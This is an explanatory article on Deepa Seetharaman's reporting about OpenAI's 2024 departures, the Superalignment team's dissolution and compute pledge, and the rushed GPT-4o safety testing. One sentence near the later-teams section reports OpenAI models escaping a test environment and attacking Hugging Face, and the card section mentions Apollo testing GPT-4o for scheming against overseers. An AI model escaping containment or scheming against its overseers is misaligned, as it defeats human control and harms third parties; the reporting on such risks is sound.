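# Deepa Seetharaman's reporting on the 2024 OpenAI departures and the turmoil over safety

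## Seetharaman, the Wall Street Journal and OpenAI before May 2024

Deepa Seetharaman is a technology reporter who covered OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, for the Wall Street Journal until 2025. In 2024 more than 20 researchers and executives quit OpenAI, including its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and Jan Leike, who ran its work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Some of those who left publicly accused OpenAI of putting products ahead of safety. Others spoke only to reporters, and anonymously. Seetharaman's fullest account of the departures, *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024), appeared on 27 September, two days after Murati announced her exit.

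Seetharaman began at Reuters, covering the stock market, the car industry and e-commerce, according to a National Press Foundation biography. She moved to the Journal in 2015 and was its lead Facebook reporter before she turned to AI. In April 2025, *WSJ tech reporter Seetharaman departing* (Roush, 2025) reported that she was leaving the Journal. She now covers OpenAI for Reuters, where she co-wrote *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (September 2026).

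### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

By 2019 the founders had decided that they needed billions of dollars, mostly for computers and staff, and that no existing legal form would let them raise the money and keep the mission first. OpenAI (2019) announced a hybrid structure, with a profit-making company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, which was 100 times their money for the first investors. One of those investors who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit.

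The nonprofit's board controlled the company. The papers investors signed opened with a big purple warning box and required them to accept that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could own a share of the company, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 but had no seat on the board, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University.

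So a few people with no money at stake could overrule everyone who had some. In 2023 those few became fewer. Three directors left within about a year, including Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, who had backed the creation of the profit-making arm. Six remained. Three worked at OpenAI:

- Sam Altman, the chief executive, who had earlier run the startup incubator Y Combinator.
- Greg Brockman, the president, whose living room was OpenAI's first office.
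- Ilya Sutskever, whom Altman had helped recruit from Google in 2015 and whose presence drew other researchers.

The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who co-founded the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley of the Rand Corporation, and Helen Toner, who worked at a research centre tied to Georgetown University. If one insider sided with them, they had four of the six votes.

Murati had no board seat, but she ran much of the company's daily business. John Schulman was another co-founder and one of its top scientists. Leike and Sutskever led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had announced in July 2023 to work on controlling AI more capable than people. OpenAI had pledged the team a share of its compute, the processing power used to train, test and run AI models.

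OpenAI kept its capped-profit structure for about a year after the 2024 departures. Seetharaman reported that investors in the autumn 2024 funding round could pull their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a for-profit company within two years. OpenAI completed its conversion on 28 October 2025, but the nonprofit kept a governing role. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the new company and appoints all of its directors. Investors now own ordinary stock. Taylor (2025), the chair of the board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit "remains in control".

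### The blip

OpenAI employees use "the blip" to refer to the days in November 2023 when the board fired Altman and he came back. The fullest early account is *Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman’s Wild Ouster From OpenAI* (Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin, 2023), based on interviews with more than a dozen insiders while the two sides were still negotiating.

At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman opened a video call in a Las Vegas hotel room, and Sutskever told him that he was fired. Nineteen minutes later the four directors removed Brockman from the board, and he quit his job in protest. The public explanation was only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. OpenAI's executives spent about 40 minutes on a call demanding examples, but the directors refused, citing legal reasons.

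On Sunday the board hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as chief executive. Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new AI unit of their own. By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to follow them there. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," Sutskever wrote on X. The board had the legal power to fire Altman, but it could not stop the staff from leaving for Microsoft. The affair lasted five days, according to Fortune (2023). Altman got his job back, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

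Sutskever believed Altman had misled OpenAI executives, and in early October he had taken roughly 20 examples to fellow directors, according to *Sam Altman’s Knack for Dodging Bullets* (Seetharaman and colleagues, 2023). People familiar with the matter said he was also upset that Altman had promoted another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, to director of research. Sutskever saw this as part of Altman's habit of promising the same resources and responsibilities to two people at once.

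The New York Times separately reported much the same story. In its account, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, Sutskever and the three outside directors believed that Altman had been dishonest. The Times reported that they conferred for months, while the Journal described weeks of talks after early October. Such small differences are typical of stories that reporters piece together from people's memories.

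### What the Journal's earlier articles added

Many people took Altman's firing and return in November 2023 for a fight over AI safety, but articles under Seetharaman's byline differ on this. On 22 November, McMillan and Seetharaman (2023), in *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley*, tied the firing to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose followers fund efforts to prevent catastrophes, including ones that AI might cause. They treated the firing as a sign of the influence of the movement and its view that AI development must slow down, and Altman's return as a sign of the limits of that influence.

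Some evidence supported this reading. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement. Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin reported that Altman felt people overly concerned with safety had taken over the board. But the three reporters also quoted a memo in which the directors told staff that the decision was "not about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances".

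Two weeks later Toner gave the Journal an interview on the record, published as *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side* (Bobrowsky and Seetharaman, 2023). She said the board had fired Altman over a lack of trust, not over safety. She also explained a remark that had startled OpenAI's executives during the crisis. When a lawyer warned that the firing might destroy the company, Toner had replied that this "would actually be consistent with the mission". She said she had taken the warning as an attempt at intimidation, and had meant only that the mission did not depend on OpenAI's survival.

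The most damaging claim in that article comes from unnamed people, not Toner, who would not discuss her dealings with Altman. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT unfavourably with the caution of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI researchers. The unnamed people said that Altman then lobbied other directors to remove her, and left one of them with the false impression that another wanted her gone.

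Trust and safety are hard to separate in this case. Directors who must ensure that a company builds a dangerous technology responsibly have a strong reason to care whether its chief executive tells them the truth, as Toner roughly argued. But nobody who voted to fire Altman says in these articles that a particular unsafe decision prompted the vote. Altman's brief removal is therefore weak evidence that safety concerns drove the departures six months later.

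*Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets*, also from December 2023, widened the story to Altman's whole career. Seetharaman and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and found earlier cases of the same complaint. Senior employees at Loopt, Altman's first startup, had twice urged its board to fire him over what they called deceptive and chaotic behaviour. Y Combinator's leaders asked him to resign in 2019 after partners alleged that he had put his own projects first. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, objected on the record to the word "fired", because Altman "agreed immediately". People familiar with the matter also said that Altman moved compute between teams with little warning, a smaller detail that matters more for the events of 2024.

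At the end of February 2024 Seetharaman reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what US companies tell investors, was examining Altman's internal communications. It had sent OpenAI a subpoena in December. The American Bankruptcy Institute's summary, *SEC Investigating Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled*, includes the cautions in her story. Some of her sources called the inquiry a predictable response to the board's "candid" statement, and one said that the SEC had not pointed to any specific statement by Altman as misleading. She also wrote, in a passage that OODA Loop reprinted, that the SEC often closes investigations without accusing anyone. The article established that an inquiry existed. Bloomberg's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024) repeated the news within hours but credited it to the Journal, so the two stories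 count as one piece of evidence.

### How she put together the September 2024 article

By September 2024 OpenAI had grown from 770 employees to 1,700 and was trying to raise $6.5 billion. Seetharaman described a company split between its original mission and its new business, as well as "chaos and infighting among executives." The Wall Street Journal ran a shortened version on its front page on 28 September under a different headline. She discussed the story the following week on the paper's podcast, The Journal, in the episode *The Big Changes Tearing OpenAI Apart*.

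She based her account on interviews with current and former employees and with people close to the company. She did not say how many, though the two long articles of 2023 had cited "more than a dozen" insiders and "dozens" of people. Apart from those quoted from public statements and posts, the only named insider who criticised the company's direction was Tim Shi, an early employee who had gone on to another AI startup. He made the mild criticism that it is hard to keep a research culture and a product culture in the same company.

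An OpenAI spokeswoman declined to respond to most of the specific points, but she rejected the general picture and the claim that Altman was detached from daily business. She also disputed what insiders said about the safety testing of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May.

Seetharaman also disclosed that News Corp, which owns the Journal, has a content-licensing deal with OpenAI. The deal is a poor reason to discount the article's criticisms, because a newspaper whose owner takes OpenAI's money has, if anything, a motive to go easy on the company. Outsiders can't tell whether the deal softened the reporting.

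The unnamed sources are a bigger problem. The reporter knows who they are and can judge whether they witnessed what they describe, but the reader has to trust that judgement. Such interviews are most reliable about events. Several people would know whether a 40-minute call or a visit to someone's house happened, and the company can deny a false account. Interviews can also show that a mood was common, if people with different interests describe it alike. In the September article, staff who welcomed the commercial turn and staff who hated it agreed that combining research with a fast-growing business had been painful.

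They are much worse at showing how common a view was. Even if Seetharaman had talked to 50 current employees, a lot for one article, that would be 3% of the staff, and people with a grievance are more likely to take a reporter's call. The letter of November 2023, which over 90% of employees supported, looks like better evidence of opinion, but people can have serious complaints about a boss and still prefer him to the collapse of their employer. *Only one person is left from this iconic photo* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) cites New York Times reporting that Murati had questioned Altman's management in a private memo and taken her concerns to the board. Days after the firing, she was working for his return.

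Unnamed sources' motives are just as hard to judge. A former employee may work for a competitor or hold a grudge, and readers who do not know the person's name cannot take that into account. Unnamed sources can also help the people being criticized. "People familiar with his thinking" told the Journal that Altman did not recall unusual complaints at Loopt.

Denials can be equally vague. Sutskever's lawyer told Seetharaman and colleagues that some accounts of his client's actions were inaccurate but did not say which, so readers can't tell which parts of the story the lawyer disputes.

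### The exits of 2024

Seetharaman named these senior departures in September. The added dates and job titles come from Quiroz-Gutierrez and from O'Brien's (2024) Associated Press report, *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*.

- 14 May: Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist, who went on to start the company Safe Superintelligence.
- By 17 May: Jan Leike, co-leader of the Superalignment team, who criticised OpenAI's priorities in public and joined Anthropic.
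- August: John Schulman, co-founder, also to Anthropic.
- August: Greg Brockman, co-founder and president, on leave until the end of the year.
- 25 September: Mira Murati, chief technology officer.
- 25 September: Bob McGrew, chief research officer.
- 25 September: Barret Zoph, a vice president of research.

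## What the departing safety leaders said in public, and the promised compute

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who ran the same team, quit within hours of each other on 14 May 2024, but their public farewells have almost nothing in common. Both wrote under their own names, so readers can judge what each man knew and what he had to gain or lose.

In a friendly farewell on X, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's trajectory had been "miraculous" and that he was confident it would build AI that is "both safe and beneficial" under its current leadership, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Ilya Sutskever Is Leaving the Company* (2024). That leadership included Altman, whom he had voted to fire six months earlier. In a message to staff that OpenAI (2024) published the same day, Altman called Sutskever "easily one of the greatest minds of our generation". He said the same of the new chief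 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whose earlier promotion had upset Sutskever.

Leike's first post was two words long: "I resigned." Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, covered it the next morning. Leike explained himself on Friday 17 May, in a thread on X. He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over its "core priorities", and they had finally "reached a breaking point", as Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quoted him. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* has longer excerpts. In them Leike made three more complaints:

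- OpenAI should spend much more of its "bandwidth" on preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and alignment, and it was not on course to do so.
- His team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. "Sometimes we were struggling for compute", he wrote, and the research was getting harder to do.
- OpenAI's "safety culture and processes" had for years "taken a backseat to shiny products".

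Leike's charges are serious but general. In these excerpts he did not name an unsafe release, give a figure for the compute shortage or accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise.

Leike's criticism is better evidence than Sutskever's praise, because a public attack was riskier than a polite goodbye for someone leaving OpenAI in May 2024. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back departing employees' vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they criticised it. Vox revealed the terms, and Kahn (2024) described them in Fortune, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Altman said that he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that he would fix the paperwork. Nothing shows that the clause influenced Sutskever, but he had a lot to lose. By May 2026 his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by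 His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Leike was not a neutral witness either, since he soon joined a competitor and most people who run a team think it deserves more resources.

The law professor Salib (2024) argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that the exits showed OpenAI had abandoned its support for safety work. OpenAI had the best models to study and plenty of money, so Salib thought researchers who believed that AI might kill everyone would leave only if that support were gone. This is too strong, because Leike could go on doing alignment research at Anthropic and only had to think that it was a better place for the work. The argument fits Sutskever even less well, because his position at OpenAI had collapsed after the blip.

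The Journal covered that collapse the same week. According to a summary by Newser, a site that condenses other outlets' stories, the Journal reported that Sutskever had never meaningfully returned to work after November and that Pachocki had been leading research informally. Kahn's sources likewise said that Sutskever had no access to the Superalignment team's work after Thanksgiving and no part in directing it. According to some other reports, he co-led the team remotely. If Kahn's sources are right, Leike was the only one of the team's two leaders with firsthand knowledge of its last six months.

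### How OpenAI dissolved the team

Bloomberg broke the news on 17 May, the day of Leike's thread. OpenAI told Bloomberg it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts" instead of keeping a separate team (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit*, 2024). The company also said the change had begun "weeks ago" (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024).

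In Kahn's account, however, OpenAI did not tell the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team until after Leike had resigned. Both accounts could be true if managers started moving people before they told everyone. But OpenAI's timeline doesn't make the company look much better. If the break-up was already under way in April, the leaders' exits did not cause it, and it may have been one of the things Leike was objecting to.

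There is a case for spreading safety researchers across a company. Axios noted that Google and Meta had made similar changes, and the companies argued that safety work should happen throughout the business, not in a silo. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the argument but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. They think a dedicated team is the best way to get safety work the resources it needs and a say in decisions. The Superalignment team is an awkward example for both sides because it was a dedicated team but, by Leike's account, still ran short of compute.

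### What OpenAI promised in July 2023

In *Introducing Superalignment*, dated 5 July 2023, OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The pledge was vague, even though the post lists Leike and Sutskever as its authors and they had the most to gain from a clear one.

The clearest part is "secured to date", which ties the pledge to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, not to what it bought later. In a hypothetical example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the pledge would be 20 units. If its total later grew to 400 units, those 20 would be only 5% of it, while someone who had heard "20% of OpenAI's compute" would expect 80.

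Many people did hear it that way. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Leike for its podcast, introduced the project as receiving "over 20%" of OpenAI's computational resources, and Salib also left out the date. Leike was more careful. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), another podcast interview, he spoke of 20% of the compute "secured so far". He still thought it was a lot, and wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount" in a tweet that appears in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

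"Over the next four years" is much harder to interpret. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%, and gave three possible readings. For the invented fleet of 100 units, they would give the team roughly these amounts:

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
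| 1% at first, the bulk in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

The team lasted a little over ten months, so only the first column applies to it. In that column, the amount of compute under the most generous reading is 20 times the amount under the least generous. Under the last reading, a single unit would have been enough to keep the promise on schedule when OpenAI dissolved the team.

It is also unclear who was meant to get the compute, because OpenAI promised it for work on the problem, not to the Superalignment team specifically. In the announcement, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. It could therefore count alignment research elsewhere in the company towards the 20%, though it could hardly count routine work on ChatGPT's behaviour, which it had described as separate. The pledge could formally remain in force after the team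 was gone, since the four years run until July 2027. But outsiders would find it very hard to check whether OpenAI was keeping its word, because no single group's budget would show this.

### What Fortune found

Kahn's investigation appeared on 21 May, four days after Leike's thread. About six people familiar with the team's work told him that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

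Researchers who needed more capacity between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute. The sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, while Mira Murati and others took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

In December 2023 the team released a paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. One source said that the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

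Five sources said the problems got worse after the blip in November, but another said the team had had them from the start. If the shortage grew after November, the team probably suffered from the loss of Sutskever, who according to Kahn's sources was the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. If it was there from the start, OpenAI was neglecting the pledge even while one of the people who wrote it sat on the board.

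Six people is a good number of sources for a team of about 25, and insiders would know about the refusals. Their accounts also support Leike's signed complaint. But they spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs, their equity or both, and Kahn published no chip counts or budget documents. His findings contradict the idea that the team got 20% from the first year, but "far less" than 20% could mean 10%, 5% or 1%. Kahn also didn't say how often other teams' flex requests failed, so it is hard to know whether OpenAI treated this team worse than the rest.

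Fortune, not the Journal, reported these findings. Seetharaman's September article quotes Leike on OpenAI's priorities but has no compute figures. The closest the Journal had come was its December 2023 report of Altman moving compute between teams.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024 for betraying its nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", WIRED reported. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher there from 2021 to 2024, testified for Musk's side. In Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she described a company that became more focused on products and eliminated both of its long-term safety teams. About half of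 her own team left rather than take another job at OpenAI. She also testified that Musk's company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety, which makes her more believable because it didn't help Musk's case. Neither WIRED nor Business Insider gives a figure for the Superalignment team's compute in its report of the testimony.

### What Altman and Brockman answered

Altman's first response to Leike was short. "he's right we have a lot more to do," he wrote on X, and he promised a longer post. It came on Saturday 18 May from Brockman, in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, with both men's names at the bottom. They began with three points about OpenAI's record and approach:

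1. OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks and opportunities of AGI. It had called for international governance "before such calls were popular" and helped to pioneer ways of testing AI for catastrophic risks.
2. It had been laying the foundations for releasing more capable systems safely. Their example was GPT-4, which had taken a great deal of safety work before its launch, and whose behaviour and abuse monitoring OpenAI had kept improving since.
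3. The future would be harder than the past, so safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework, its rules for rating a model's dangerous abilities and deciding whether to release it, for this purpose.

They then wrote that AI systems that take actions on users' behalf would need a lot of foundational work to be safe, including on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check. They did not know when OpenAI would reach its "safety bar for releases", and wrote that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". They also promised rigorous testing, continued work with governments and safety research "targeting different timescales".

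The remark about release timelines most directly answers Leike's charge about shiny products. But they expressed only a willingness to delay releases, and gave no example of a launch that OpenAI had delayed. They more or less agreed with him about preparing for future models, but committed no people, money or chips to it.

They did not address the complaint about compute, the 20% pledge, or the end of the Superalignment team, which had been in the news for a day. Their silence doesn't prove that OpenAI was failing to meet its pledge, since companies often avoid arguing with a departing executive about numbers. But if OpenAI had been meeting it, it could easily have said so here or in response to Kahn's request for comment.

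Kahn thought the post showed a shift towards testing models already in development and away from theoretical work on controlling much more powerful ones. If that is right, the two sides disagreed about what safety work is for. Altman and Brockman could sincerely believe they took safety seriously while Leike saw them deprive the work he considered essential of resources.

### The new committee and the researchers who left

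At the end of May, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee. The directors on it were Altman, board chair Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). Five senior employees also joined, including Pachocki and John Schulman. The committee had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards and would then make recommendations to the full board.

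The committee's job was quite different from the old team's, although Morris described them as having the same charge. The Superalignment researchers had been trying to invent methods for controlling future AI, while the committee reviewed the company's decisions and advised the board. The committee also had an obvious flaw, since Altman was helping to judge the safety of a company he ran. He was off the committee by September, when Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and new board member, became its chair. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to tell Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, why Altman had left the committee.

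Meanwhile, researchers kept leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, quit in April 2024. That August, he told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. Those who had left included Schulman, Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," Kokotajlo said.

Kokotajlo's count is on the record and fairly specific, but it is one person's estimate, made four months after he left. It also depends on who counts as working on AGI safety rather than the safety of current products. He acknowledged that he could not speak to everyone's reasons for leaving, and that some former Superalignment researchers were doing similar work on other teams. In the statement Goldman published, OpenAI's spokesperson did not dispute the numbers and said the company was proud of its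 record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, gave this some support in October when he cited limits on publishing as one reason for his resignation. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI.

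### Later safety teams

OpenAI disbanded Brundage's AGI Readiness team when he left. Lilian Weng, who led its safety systems work, left in November 2024. OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months, and the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) called the team Superalignment's successor.

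In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, and Weng's successor, Johannes Heidecke, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. OpenAI had given much the same reason for dissolving the Superalignment team. Critics replied that safety staff who report to the head of research have less power to delay a product.

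OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. The company moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the role by April 2025, when a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams were sharing the preparedness work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

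OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, which had also described senior staff taking over separate risks within existing teams. The two sides therefore mostly disagree about whether that arrangement still counts as a team.

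## What insiders said about the testing of GPT-4o

The Preparedness team got its first big job in spring 2024, when OpenAI was about to launch GPT-4o. Seetharaman's September article has a detailed account of the testing, from people familiar with the project. It is the most specific safety claim in the article, and readers can check parts of it against OpenAI's own documents. In her account:

1. Researchers had to do more comprehensive safety testing than they had first planned, and they had nine days for it.
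2. Executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference and take attention away from it.
3. Safety staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their work.
4. The first results, from incomplete data, indicated that GPT-4o was safe enough to release.
5. After the launch, a further analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standards for persuasion, meaning its ability to change people's beliefs and draw them into dangerous or illegal behaviour.
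6. The team told senior executives and worked on a fix. Some employees said that with more time they could have dealt with the problem before it reached users.

In the article, OpenAI's spokeswoman responded only to the part about persuasion. She said that a flaw in the methodology had made the risk look higher than it was, that GPT-4o had met OpenAI's conditions for release, and that the company stood by its "medium risk" rating. OpenAI therefore accepts that its staff got a worrying result after the launch but denies that the result was correct.

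### What the 2023 rules allowed

OpenAI published the internal standards in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), about five months before GPT-4o's launch. The framework covered four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy or improve itself without human help.

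In each category the Preparedness team gave a model one of four ratings, from low to critical. It was supposed to do this twice, once for a version without safeguards that staff had tuned for misuse, and once for the version with safeguards. Safeguards could include training the model to refuse certain requests or letting only trusted customers use it. The rating with safeguards decided whether OpenAI could release the model. For persuasion, the scale looked like this:

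| Level | What the model can produce | Release allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Content about as persuasive as a low-quality article | Yes |
| Medium | Content about as persuasive as typical human work, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source | Yes |
| High | Content about as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | No |
| Critical | Content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | No, and OpenAI must also stop making the model more capable |

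OpenAI did not define a "country-wide change agent", but wrote that a model at this level could dramatically affect elections. It also called its thresholds for medium and above "speculative".

The team's findings went to a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company, which made a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decided, and the board could reverse the decision. The leadership could also decide without the advisory group.

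These rules allowed a model to go from low to medium, so "exceeded internal standards" is a serious charge only if the later analysis rated GPT-4o high. Seetharaman did not name the level, but it was probably high, since OpenAI would hardly have defended its medium rating against another medium result. Four days later, Fortune's *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reported that a safety researcher had told colleagues GPT-4o might be a "high" risk for persuasion.

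OpenAI's ban on release applied to the model with its safeguards on, and neither article makes clear which version the researcher tested, so even a high rating would not prove that OpenAI had broken its rules. The framework used high persuasion risk as a worked example. In it, before launch, the company holds the model back, adds safeguards until the rating falls to medium, tightens security against foreign disinformation groups and has an outside auditor confirm the result. In May 2024, GPT-4o had already been released when the result came in, so the team could at best fix it quickly.

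### What OpenAI published in August

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), its public safety report on the model, is dated 8 August, twelve weeks after the launch. According to the card, the Safety Advisory Group recommended rating GPT-4o "borderline medium" for persuasion before safeguards and low in every other category. A model's overall rating was its highest risk rating in any category, so GPT-4o was rated medium risk overall.

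OpenAI tested text and voice separately. For text, it measured how much articles and chatbots from GPT-4o changed people's opinions on political topics, and compared them with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o's output was not more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive than the writers' articles in three of the twelve cases. Under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance, this "marginally crossed into medium risk".

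The voice study measured shifts in which party people would support, among more than 3,800 participants in US states without a close Senate race. GPT-4o's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human-made clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of talking to a person. Both effects had almost disappeared a week later. OpenAI rated voice as low risk.

These results fit the medium level quite well. They fall far short of the ability to swing a national election, which makes OpenAI's explanation more believable. A model that roughly ties with professional writers in one study is unlikely to be a country-wide change agent in the next, and a flawed test may well explain the difference. But the gap also raises doubts about OpenAI's testing. If its methods could rate the same model both near the bottom of medium and at high, then a reassuring result that nobody had time to double-check was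 not very reliable either.

The card does not settle the dispute, because its section on persuasion mentions neither a higher result nor a flawed test. OpenAI may have omitted them, or it may not yet have done the later analysis, which neither the Journal nor Fortune dated. OpenAI did write that it had "updated the study methodology" for voice, but it gave no reason, and nothing connects the change to the flaw its spokeswoman described. Outsiders would need the later analysis, an explanation of the error and a corrected result to judge her claim.

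No outside organisation described in the card checked the persuasion rating. Two independent groups, METR and Apollo Research, tested GPT-4o for other dangerous abilities after the text version was public. METR tested whether the model could carry out long tasks on its own, and Apollo tested whether it could scheme against its overseers.

The card shows that GPT-4o's safety testing lasted longer than the nine days a reader might infer from the newspapers. More than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages between them, had been trying to provoke bad behaviour from various versions since early March. They continued until late June because OpenAI had not yet released the voice features. The Preparedness tests also ran during development, with "a final sweep before model launch", which is probably what the nine days refer to. This sweep still mattered most for the decision, because it covered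 the model OpenAI was about to release.

### Three newspapers, perhaps the same witnesses

The Washington Post first reported the rushed tests in July 2024, in a story that the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through the new tests to meet a May launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

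| | Washington Post, July | Seetharaman, September | Kahn and colleagues, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the tests | One week | Nine days | Nine days |
| Working hours | Not given | 20-hour days | More than 20 hours a day |
| State of the tests at launch | Complete, according to a member of the team | Incomplete data, not double-checked | Not entirely finished or verified |
| Persuasion result after launch | Not mentioned | Above internal standards | Possibly "high" |
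| OpenAI's answer | It "didn't cut corners" | The later result came from a flawed method | The later result came from a flawed method |

All three agree that OpenAI rushed the tests to meet a fixed date. The small difference between a week and nine days might only depend on whether people counted the preparations.

The best evidence that the testing was rushed comes from OpenAI's own representatives. A member of the Preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to finish the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed". He said that in April he and company leaders, including Murati, had agreed on a "fallback plan" to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests found anything alarming. By his account, the team did practice runs for weeks and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.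 It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results. "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again,'" he told the Post. An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held, admitted that the launch had been "stressful for our teams" and promised more time in future.

The fallback plan makes the launch party look less reckless, since OpenAI had a tested model to celebrate either way. But it also undermines the company's later statement to Fortune that only its safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. If the tests of GPT-4o had gone badly, OpenAI would have launched the tested model instead on the same date. Fortune's sources said that OpenAI set the date because of Google. It launched GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's conference opened. One of the sources said that the safety teams begged Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed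 launches for them before, but this time she said that the date could not move.

The persuasion result has much less support. The Post's article, published two months after the launch, does not mention it. Kahn and colleagues wrote that multiple sources had independently confirmed "aspects" of the Journal's timeline, but they did not say which. They attributed the persuasion story to a single source, who was describing what a researcher had told others, so it may be second-hand. They were also more cautious, using "seemed to" and "might" where Seetharaman wrote that an analysis "found" that GPT-4o exceeded the standard.

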